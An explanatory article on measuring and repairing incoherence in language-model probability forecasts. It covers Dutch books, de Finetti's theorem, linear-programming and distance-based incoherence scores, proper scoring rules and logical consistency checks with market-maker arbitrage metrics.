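# Measuring and repairing incoherence in AI probability forecasts

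## Coherent probabilities and sure-loss bets

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for something that will turn out true or false. Weather services publish them for rain, prediction markets produce them as prices, and people now ask language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) for them on anything from elections to share prices. When questions are logically linked, their probabilities constrain one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI forecaster that puts the Democrats and the Republicans each at a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. We can tell before the election that something is wrong, because the two forecasts are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution over the possible results could produce both.

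Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the mathematics of incoherence in the 1920s and 1930s as a theory of human belief. Their main method is to treat every stated probability as the price of a bet, then look for a combination of bets that wins whatever happens.

### Events, worlds and forecasts

An event is something that will turn out true or false. A forecast is the probability the system states for an event, as distinct from anything it may "believe" internally. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, accordingly treat coherence as a property of responses. Elicitation is how the forecast is obtained, including the wording, the context, and whether the question is asked alone or with others. Changing the elicitation can change the forecast. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests fixing one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of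 questions and testing coherence only within that role, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

A world is one logically possible combination of true and false for all the events in question. Let A be "it rains in Boston tomorrow" and B be "it rains in New York tomorrow", and let the third event be "A and B". Three events have eight combinations of true and false, but only four are worlds, because "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. Suppose a system forecasts 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for "A and B".

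| Event | World 1: rain in both | World 2: Boston only | World 3: New York only | World 4: rain in neither | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The zeros and ones form a matrix M, with a row for each event and a column for each world. A probability distribution over worlds is a list π of non-negative numbers, one per world, that add up to 1. An event's probability under π is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which the event is true, and the product Mπ lists these sums for all events. A list of forecasts p is coherent if p = Mπ for some π, and the coherent set contains all such lists.

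Each column of M represents a world as a point in space. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that the coherent set is the convex hull of those points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For the two cities, it is a tetrahedron inside the unit cube, with corners at (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The tetrahedron fills a sixth of the cube, so three numbers picked at random would be incoherent five times in six. The point (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) lies just outside the tetrahedron.

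### The basic identities

Most incoherence that people notice breaks one of a few familiar rules.

| Relation between events | What coherence requires | Everyday forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a train has a 30% chance of being late, it has a 70% chance of not being late |
| Partition (exactly one event happens) | The probabilities add up to 1 | Home win 50%, draw 30%, away win 20% |
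| Implication (A cannot happen without B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Ten centimetres of snow cannot be likelier than snow |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) | If two guests are each 80% likely to come, the chance that both come is between 60% and 80% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 20% chance of a late flight, and a 50% chance of missing the connection if it is late, make a 10% chance of both |

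The lower bound on conjunctions is the least obvious of these. If two guests each have a 20 percent chance of staying away, the chance that at least one stays away is at most 40 percent, so the chance that both come is at least 60 percent.

Paleka and colleagues build ten automatic checks from rules of this kind. One requires equal forecasts for two wordings of the same question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) explains that the other rules depend on this one, because if probabilities attach to descriptions and not to the events themselves, the axioms of probability have nothing to constrain. The paper tests language-model agents on different descriptions of one event, chains of six nested events, and normalization, the requirement that probabilities satisfy an exact sum.

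The geometry above and the theorem below concern unconditional events. Conditional forecasts need separate handling because their coherence rule multiplies two forecasts, so the lists of forecasts that satisfy it do not form a convex set, and because a bet on "B given A" is void if A turns out false.

The forecasts in the rain example violate the conjunction rule. If the probabilities of rain in the two cities are 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of rain in both must be at least 0.3, but the system gave 0.2. Its forecasts imply that the probability of rain in at least one city, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), is 1.1, which exceeds the maximum of 1. The inconsistency appears only when all three forecasts are combined, since any two of them are compatible.

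### A bet that cannot lose

The forecast of 0.6 for A can be treated as the price at which the forecaster will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains in Boston and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the stated probabilities that earns the bettor a profit whatever happens. To make one from the rain forecasts, the bettor sells a ticket on A for 0.6, sells a ticket on B for 0.7, and buys one on "A and B" for 0.2. The bettor then holds 1.1 before the outcomes are known.

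| World | Pays out on A | Pays out on B | Collects on "A and B" | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Boston only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| New York only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rain in neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The bettor makes at least 0.1, the amount by which the forecasts overshoot 1. In general, if b is the list of stakes, with a negative stake for a sale, the profit in world j is the sum over events i of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The stakes above are (−1, −1, 1). Multiplying all the stakes by a hundred multiplies the profit by a hundred, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no diagnostic. A measure of how incoherent the forecasts are needs a cap on the stakes.

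### De Finetti's theorem

By de Finetti's theorem, forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Both directions have short proofs.

Suppose first that the forecasts are coherent, so that p = Mπ for some distribution π. The bettor's profit, averaged over the worlds with weights π, is b · (Mπ − p), which is zero for any stakes b. Profits that average to zero cannot all be positive, so there is no Dutch book.

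For the other half, suppose that p lies outside the coherent set. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a blog post on formal philosophy, presents the geometry. The coherent set is closed and convex, so it has one point c nearest to p. The bettor sets the stakes to b = c − p. Consider the hyperplane (a flat surface, in as many dimensions as needed) that passes through c at right angles to the line from p to c. Every world lies on this surface or on the side away from p. If a world lay on the same side as p, a short step from c towards that world would stay inside the coherent set and end closer to p, so c would not be the nearest point. Therefore, for every world w, b · (w − p) is at least the squared length of b, which is positive, so the bettor profits in every world.

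In the rain example, the hyperplane contains the face of the tetrahedron where P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 1. Worlds 1, 2 and 3 are the corners of that face, so they all yield the same profit. World 4 is on the far side of the hyperplane from the forecasts and yields more. The shortest move from the forecasts to the face lowers the forecasts for A and B and raises the one for "A and B" by equal amounts, which matches selling the bets on A and B and buying the bet on "A and B".

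Sources disagree about who first proved the first half above, often called the converse theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits it to independent papers by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, replies that de Finetti proved both directions in 1931 and cites the pages for each, so the earlier date is better supported.

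The word "exactly" makes the theorem useful for testing AI systems, because it means that a search for Dutch books covers every constraint that probability theory places on a given set of forecasts. This includes constraints that a list of identities might omit because nobody has thought to write them down. As Andrews notes, a model that passes cannot fail any further coherence test on the same answers.

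Philosophers have mostly used the theorem to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational, and that argument faces serious objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several. A person can refuse to bet. A careless opponent might take the wrong side of the bets and give the incoherent person a sure gain. Someone who has four dollars and needs two for the bus might sensibly accept either of two bets costing two dollars each, but not both. These objections all challenge the step from "exploitable" to "irrational", which research on AI forecasts doesn't need. Nobody can actually trade against the predictions that Andrews and Sarkar collect, and they use "profit" only as a measure of incoherence.

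A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so assigning it a probability below 1 is incoherent, even if no one has found the proof. Full coherence therefore requires a forecaster to see every logical consequence, which is a demanding standard for both people and machines when the questions are hard enough.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, forecasts can also be tested with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If it rains in Boston only, the forecasts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 have squared errors of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, and a Brier score of 0.23. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*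 (Brier, 1950) addressed a controversy over how to grade weather forecasts that was already half a century old.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but announces x. The expected squared error is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when x = p, so honesty gives the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Predd and colleagues give an example with p = 0.6, where an honest announcement has an expected penalty of 0.24 and exaggerating to 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. Absolute error is not proper, because exaggerating can lower the expected penalty. For the same p, the penalty is 0.48 for an honest announcement, 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and 0.40 for announcing certainty.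 The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

Coherence concerns only whether forecasts are consistent with one another. Accuracy is how close forecasts are to the outcomes, and calibration, which the European weather centre ECMWF calls reliability, means that events forecast with probability p occur with frequency p. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, but will do terribly on accuracy and calibration.

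### Why separate sessions invite incoherence

When one user asks a chatbot about rain in Boston and another asks about rain in both cities, the two sessions share no memory. Evaluators also keep queries separate. Paleka and colleagues ask the forecaster each question separately, and Andrews and Sarkar send every query to an independent session. To stay coherent under these conditions, a system would have to arrive at the same distribution over worlds every time without seeing its earlier answers.

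Training does little to make a language model's probabilities coherent. Models learn mainly by predicting text, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that this objective never scores one proposition across two contexts. The argument uses an idealised body of text in which half the writers assert a claim, half deny it, and the two camps tend to write in different styles. Suppose those who assert the claim produce 60 percent of the formal writing and 40 percent of the informal writing. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. Someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 gains 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. Both numbers are correct as predictions about text, because style is evidence about the writer. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about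 the claim, and neither more data nor a larger model would close the gap. This argument explains inconsistencies between wordings or formats. Dragonevskiy explains violations within a single format by limits in what models can represent, particularly negation.

Random variation between answers seems to explain less of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each question five times, and 95 percent of the answers were identical all five times. Asking about related events together made far more difference. The model's incoherence almost disappeared when a single query listed all 14 events about a share's next-day return.

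## Measuring a whole set of forecasts by betting loss or distance

The profit from a Dutch book can measure incoherence if the stakes are limited. One simple limit is to give the bettor one unit of stake to divide among the events. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the guaranteed profit, the largest profit the bettor can secure in every world under that limit. Andrews also calls this the sure-loss magnitude.

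### The linear program

In the notation used above, where M records which events are true in which worlds, p lists the forecasts and b lists the stakes, the guaranteed profit is

max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

The bettor chooses the stakes, and the inner minimum selects the world in which those stakes do worst. The value is never negative, because the bettor can always stake nothing. By de Finetti's theorem, it is positive exactly when the forecasts are incoherent.

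The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but two standard substitutions remove them. Let t stand for the profit in the worst world, and write each stake as bᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ is the amount bought and vᵢ the amount sold. The task is then to maximise t under these constraints:

- Σᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every world j
- Σᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ) ≤ 1
- uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0 for every event i

This is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it. The running time grows polynomially with the number of events and worlds, but n events can have up to 2ⁿ worlds.

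For the earlier forecasts of 0.6 for rain in Boston, 0.7 for rain in New York and 0.2 for rain in both, the best bets are the same Dutch book as before, scaled down to a total stake of 1. The bettor sells a third of a ticket on each city and buys a third of a ticket on "both". The profit is 1/30, or about 0.033, in the three worlds where it rains in at least one city, and more if it rains in neither.

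In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. The program buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one, stakes that show which forecasts conflict and guarantee a profit of about 0.011.

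### Why the guaranteed profit is a distance

The same number is also the smallest d for which some coherent list of forecasts differs from p by at most d in every entry. Mathematicians call this the sup-norm or Chebyshev distance, and a plainer name is "largest-coordinate distance". Andrews and Sarkar prove the equality in three steps.

1. **From worlds to distributions.** Fix the stakes b. If π is a probability distribution over worlds, the average profit under π is b · (Mπ − p). An average can't fall below the lowest of the numbers averaged, and π may put all its weight on the worst world. The minimum over distributions therefore equals the minimum over worlds.

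2. **Swapping the order.** The expression b · (Mπ − p) is linear in π when b is fixed, and it is linear in b, apart from no added constant, when π is fixed. The permitted stakes and the distributions both form closed, bounded, convex sets. Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that max over b of min over π equals min over π of max over b. The bettor does as well by committing to stakes first as by waiting to see π.

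3. **Solving the inner problem.** With π fixed, let d = Mπ − p be the list of gaps between the coherent forecasts and the stated ones. Then b · d ≤ Σᵢ|bᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ|dᵢ|, because the absolute stakes add up to at most 1. The bettor reaches this ceiling by putting the whole unit on the event with the largest gap, buying if the stated forecast is too low and selling if it is too high.

The remaining expression is the minimum over π of maxᵢ|(Mπ − p)ᵢ|. As π varies, Mπ takes every value in the coherent set, so this minimum is the distance from p to that set, measured by the largest coordinate difference.

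For the rain forecasts, the coherent list (0.567, 0.667, 0.233) differs from the stated one by 1/30 in every entry. It comes from weights of 0.233 on rain in both cities, 0.333 on Boston only, 0.433 on New York only and 0 on neither. No bets can guarantee more than the distance from the stated list to any coherent list. This follows from the first and third steps without the minimax theorem. The bets above guarantee 1/30 and this list is 1/30 away, so no other bets can guarantee more and no coherent list is closer. Anyone can check a solver's answer the same way, with one set of bets and one coherent list.

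### Other limits on the stakes

Only the third step uses the limit on total stakes, so changing the limit changes the distance. If the bettor may stake up to 1 on each event separately, the best response to a list of gaps d is to stake 1 on the profitable side of every event, which earns Σᵢ|dᵢ|. The guaranteed profit is then the smallest sum of absolute changes that makes the forecasts coherent. If instead the squares of the stakes may add up to at most 1, the best stakes are proportional to the gaps, and the distance is Euclidean.

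| Limit on the stakes | Matching distance to the coherent set | Rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute stakes add up to at most 1 | Largest single change | 0.033 |
| Squared stakes add up to at most 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.058 |
| Each absolute stake is at most 1 | Sum of absolute changes | 0.1 |

The three values are 0.1/3, 0.1/√3 and 0.1. The match between separate caps and the sum of absolute changes holds for unconditional forecasts. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, credit it to De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. The largest-coordinate and sum distances can be computed with linear programming, while the Euclidean distance needs quadratic programming, as Finger (2016) points out in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsistency and Modelling*.

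The distances also differ in which coherent list counts as nearest. The Euclidean distance always gives a single nearest list, which for the rain forecasts is the one above. Under the sum distance, many lists tie for nearest to these forecasts. Cutting Boston to 0.5, cutting New York to 0.6, or raising "both" to 0.3 each gives a coherent list at a distance of 0.1. The sum distance therefore measures how much correction the forecasts need, but it doesn't determine which forecasts to change.

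### When the measures disagree

Two hypothetical forecasters each answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, giving one probability for each event and another for its complement. Forecaster X gives 0.6 and 0.6 on the first question and a coherent 0.5 and 0.5 on the other nine. Forecaster Y gives 0.55 and 0.55 on all ten. Because the questions are unrelated, every combination of answers is possible, so we can find the nearest coherent forecasts one pair at a time. For both forecasters, these are 0.5 and 0.5 on every question.

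| Measure | X: one pair at 0.6 and 0.6 | Y: ten pairs at 0.55 and 0.55 | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | 0.1 | 0.05 | X |
| Euclidean | 0.141 | 0.224 | Y |
| Sum | 0.2 | 1.0 | Y |

The ranking reverses because the two measures limit the bettor's stakes differently. Against X, the bettor sells two tickets for 1.2 and pays out 1, making 0.2 on a total stake of 2, or 0.1 per unit. Each of Y's pairs yields only 0.1 on the same stake, or 0.05 per unit, and spreading the stake over all ten pairs doesn't improve that rate. X therefore scores worse per unit staked because it has the worst single fault. If each ticket has its own cap instead, the bettor can exploit all ten of Y's pairs in full and collect 1.0, so Y's total error is five times X's.

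Philosophers have argued about which of these measures should count as the "degree of incoherence". Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares three kinds of candidate for measuring a person's overall incoherence: a qualitative measure based on coherent subsets, betting losses under various limits, and distances. The objection to dividing the loss by total stakes is that the score then depends only on the worst Dutch book. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain, 0.5 to no rain and 0.9 to a logical truth. The bettor does best by ignoring the rain forecasts and buying a bet on the logical truth, for a profit of 0.1 per unit staked. If the person then makes the rain forecasts coherent, the score stays at 0.1, whereas the sum distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1. According to De Bona and Staffel, Staffel later chose to cap each bet's stake at 1, which gives the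 sum distance.

The degree of inconsistency in *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability Based on Łukasiewicz Logic* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because it is the largest-coordinate distance. In one of the paper's examples, one event has conflicting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 and an unrelated event has a probability of 0.6, which gives a degree of 0.05. The degree stays at 0.05 when the unrelated event is given a second, conflicting probability of 0.7.

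Their remedy is to work in rounds. They first find the worst conflicts and loosen only the forecasts involved, then measure the remaining conflict in the next round. When one event has forecasts of 0.3 and 0.4, another has 0.6 and 0.8, and a third has only 0.7, the incoherence levels in successive rounds are 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Flaminio and colleagues use the procedure to repair conflicting information, but the list of levels would also describe incoherence more fully than the first level alone.

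None of these scores shows which coherent forecasts a person ought to hold. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek (2022) replies to Staffel with the case of someone who knows that a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, but gives 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. A bettor can make a guaranteed profit of 0.3 per unit of stake against these forecasts. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 or to 0.2 and 0.8 would reduce that profit to zero, but only the second pair matches the coin's known chances. Konek concludes that exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action.

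### Dividing by the money each side risks

*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) had already proposed a different solution to the problem of scale. It treats each bet as an investment and divides the sure loss by the money that one side puts up. When a ticket that pays 1 sells for 0.6, the buyer puts up 0.6 and the seller puts up 0.4. The "rate of profit" is the bettor's guaranteed gain divided by the amount the bettor puts up, and the "rate of loss" is the same gain divided by the amount the forecaster puts up.

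In the rain example, the bettor sells tickets at 0.6 and 0.7 and buys one at 0.2, risking 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The forecaster risks 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1. Dividing the guaranteed gain of 0.1 by the bettor's risk gives a rate of profit of 0.111, and dividing it by the forecaster's risk gives a rate of loss of 0.048. Dividing it by the total stake of 3 gives 0.033 again, which is the largest-coordinate distance.

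The choice of denominator can also change which bets are best. A follow-up paper, *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999), works through the case where exactly one of several events will happen. Suppose a football forecaster gives 0.6 to a home win, 0.7 to a draw and 0.2 to an away win. (The numbers match the rain example, but the logical relations differ.) The forecasts add up to 1.5, so the bettor wants to sell bets.

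| Tickets sold | Guaranteed gain | Bettor risks | Gain per unit the bettor risks | Gain per unit of total stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Home win and draw only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.15 |

Selling the away-win ticket brings in only 0.2 and ties up 0.8 of the bettor's money. A bettor who cares about the return on that money leaves the ticket out, while one with a limit on total stakes sells all three. Anyone who uses the stakes to find the faulty forecasts will therefore get different answers from the two measures. If the forecasts add up to a total s below 1, both bettors buy every ticket in equal amounts, and the rate of profit is (1 − s)/s.

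### Requirements that conflict

De Bona and Finger showed that three natural requirements for a measure contradict each other, so together they can't settle which one to choose. Finger explains the conflict as follows.

*Consistency* requires a score of zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. *Continuity* requires that small changes in the forecasts change the score only slightly. This rules out a measure that gives 0 to coherent forecasts and 1 to all others, because its score jumps from 0 to 1 when a pair of forecasts moves from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.501.

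*Independence* requires that the score stay the same when we delete a forecast that belongs to no minimal inconsistent set, and so seems to play no part in any conflict. A minimal inconsistent set is an incoherent group of forecasts that becomes coherent if any one of them is dropped. The three rain forecasts form such a set.

The contradiction appears when the forecasts for a football match are 0.6 for a home win, 0.4 + ε for a draw and 0.3 for an away win, where ε is a small positive number.

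1. The home-win and draw forecasts add up to more than 1, so those two conflict by themselves. The away-win forecast is compatible with either one alone. The only minimal inconsistent set is therefore the home win and the draw.
2. By independence, deleting the away-win forecast changes nothing, so all three forecasts together have the same score as the first two.
3. Now let ε shrink to zero. The first two forecasts approach 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent, so by consistency and continuity their score approaches zero.
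4. The score for all three must approach zero as well. By continuity, the forecasts 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 then score zero, although they add up to 1.3. That violates consistency.

De Bona and Finger give up independence because minimal inconsistent sets miss part of the conflict. In the match, the away-win forecast contributes most of the excess, but these sets leave it out because the other two forecasts already conflict slightly. To replace independence, De Bona and Finger consider widening the forecasts into intervals until some probability distribution fits them all. A widening is minimal if narrowing any interval would make the forecasts incoherent again. A forecast is "innocuous" if no minimal widening changes it, and the new condition requires the score to stay the same only when an innocuous forecast is deleted. The away-win forecast is not innocuous, because one way to restore coherence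 involves lowering it.

All the distances discussed here satisfy the weaker requirement, as well as consistency and continuity. Infinitely many other measures do too. These requirements therefore exclude crude counts but don't determine which of the largest-coordinate, Euclidean and sum distances to use.

### What a score depends on

Adding events can raise any of the three distances but never lower it. The bettor can put a stake of zero on the new events and keep the same profit. Similarly, a coherent list for the larger set remains coherent after the extra entries are deleted, so the forecasts for the smaller set can't be further from coherence. Any two of the rain forecasts score zero, and adding the third raises the largest-coordinate score to 0.033. A model that scores 0.01 on 14 events may therefore be no more coherent than one that scores 0.02 on 50, so comparing models requires scoring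 them on the same events.

How a score grows as questions are added depends on the measure. When two groups of events are logically unrelated, their sum scores add, while the largest-coordinate score of the combined set is the higher of the two groups' scores. Andrews and Sarkar see this when they pool questions about two shares without asking any that link them. Repeating questions has a similar effect. If a tester asks for the pair of forecasts twice and gets 0.6 and 0.6 each time, the sum score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the largest-coordinate score stays at 0.1.

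Dividing the sum score by the number of forecasts creates a related problem, because a tester could then make any model look better by adding easy questions. Forecaster X's bad pair has an average change of 0.1 per forecast, but the average falls to 0.01 when the nine coherent pairs are included.

The largest-coordinate score can also mislead, because it shrinks when many forecasts share one error. A finely divided question can therefore get a low score even when the total is badly wrong. Suppose ten ranges cover every possible inflation rate, and a forecaster gives each range 0.11. The total is 1.1, as it is for a complement pair at 0.55 and 0.55, so the sum score is 0.1 in both cases. The largest-coordinate score is 0.05 for the pair but only 0.01 for the ranges, since lowering each of the ten forecasts by 0.01 makes them total 1.

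When a model answers the same questions several times, we can score each run and average the scores, or average the answers and score the result. All three distances are convex, so the second method can't give a higher score than the first. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 for an event and its complement on one run, and 0.4 and 0.4 on the next. Each run scores 0.1 on the largest-coordinate measure, but the averaged answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which score zero. Andrews and Sarkar normally score each run separately and then average the scores, which keeps the incoherence that a user would see in a single run. Scoring the averaged answers would instead test a forecaster that pools several runs before it replies.

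### Matching the measure to the purpose

All three distances are zero for exactly the same forecasts, so the choice between them hardly matters when testing only whether forecasts are coherent. In practice, the test needs some tolerance for rounding, and the largest-coordinate distance is the most convenient for this. Rounding coherent forecasts to whole percentages moves each one by at most 0.005, so the score can't exceed 0.005 however many events there are. The sum score for 14 events could reach 0.07. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, which limits the effect of rounding on their measure to 0.00005, so they can attribute anything above that to the model.

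The largest-coordinate distance also suits a user who wants to know how far the forecasts must move at worst, or how much an opponent with a limited total stake could win. It tracks gradual improvement poorly because it can stay fixed while a model corrects every conflict except the worst. The sum distance is better for tracking total error on a fixed list of questions, provided the list doesn't count some questions several times. The Euclidean distance is directly connected to the Brier score, which also squares differences, so it is the natural choice for replacing incoherent forecasts with coherent ones. The rates of profit and loss are suited to settings where someone has to put up money, such as a prediction market.

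When two models answer the same questions, publishing both the largest-coordinate and the sum scores requires solving one extra linear program. If both scores rank the same model first, the ranking doesn't depend on which score a reader prefers. If they disagree, as they do for X and Y, one model has the worse single conflict and the other has more total error.

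## Measuring single logical checks

The linear program needs a full list of worlds, and it can't handle conditional forecasts. Many evaluations of AI forecasters use a simpler method. Researchers ask the forecaster a small group of linked questions, usually two to four, check the answers against one rule of probability, and repeat this for hundreds of groups.

### The ten checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. In the table, A, B and C are events and P(A) is the forecast for A.

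| Check | Questions asked | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; B, which is A in other words | P(A) = P(B) |
| Consequence | A; B, which A implies | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
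| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(all three) |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

No single check is very useful on its own. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. The same forecaster fails Cond, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and fails But, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1, not 0.5.

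A language model writes the linked questions from a stock of ordinary forecasting questions. It also rates how relevant the questions in each candidate pair are to each other, to screen out unrelated combinations such as SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejects groups in which the intended logical relation doesn't hold. This step matters because an error in a question can be mistaken for incoherence in the forecasts. For example, if the "not A" question resolves on slightly different terms from A, the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

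### The trouble with raw gaps

The simplest score is the amount by which the forecasts miss the condition. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) scores negation and paraphrase this way. For Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), it uses the square root of the gap. It counts any score above 0.2 as a strong violation, so the cut-off is a gap of 0.2 for negation but only 0.04 for Bayes' rule. The rates of strong violation for the two rules therefore aren't comparable.

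Raw gaps also don't reflect where on the scale the forecasts lie. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A", and another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. But the second forecaster's two answers imply an 11 percent and a 1 percent chance that A fails, and an insurer using these numbers could charge one customer eleven times as much as another.

Squaring the gap doesn't help, since both pairs then score 0.01. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) still uses squared gaps for complements and partitions, and plain gaps for nested events. It reports each kind of violation separately.

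### Profit against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues replace the raw gap with a guaranteed betting profit, which they call the arbitrage metric. This profit is finite because prices move against the bettor, whereas the linear program keeps it finite by limiting the bettor's stake.

The counterparty is a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that the economist Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets. It quotes a price for each event and raises the price as people buy. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader who moves the prices earns the resulting improvement in the logarithmic score. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, the profit is log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. (All logarithms here are natural, and the market maker's subsidy, which scales every profit, is 1.)

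For negation, let a be the forecast for A and b the forecast for "not A". The market maker opens with these as its prices, and a trader moves them to x and 1 − x, which are coherent. The trader's combined profit on the two questions is:

- log(x/a) + log(x/(1 − b)) if A happens
- log((1 − x)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − x)/b) if A doesn't happen

Raising x increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the worst case is best where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

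x/(1 − x) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)],

and substituting this x into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader moves the prices to 0.449 and 0.551. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033, which add up to 0.972, so V is about 0.057. The trader moves these prices to 0.966 and 0.034. Both pairs have the same raw gap, but V is more than five times as large for the second.

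The formula for two wordings of one question is the same, with the second forecast in place of 1 − b. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, the trader moves both prices to 0.555 and makes 0.095 whether the answer is yes or no. The log-odds of the new price, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), is the average of the two forecasts' log-odds.

Cond also has a closed form, which is the paraphrase formula applied to P(A) × P(B given A) and P(A and B), as if the product were a second forecast for "A and B". Suppose a system gives a 20 percent chance of a late flight, a 50 percent chance of missing the connection if the flight is late, and a 20 percent chance of both. The product is 0.1 and the direct forecast is 0.2, so V is 0.020. For most of the other checks, Paleka and colleagues compute the profit numerically. They adjust the prices so that the profit grows at the same rate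 in every world, and stop when the prices are coherent.

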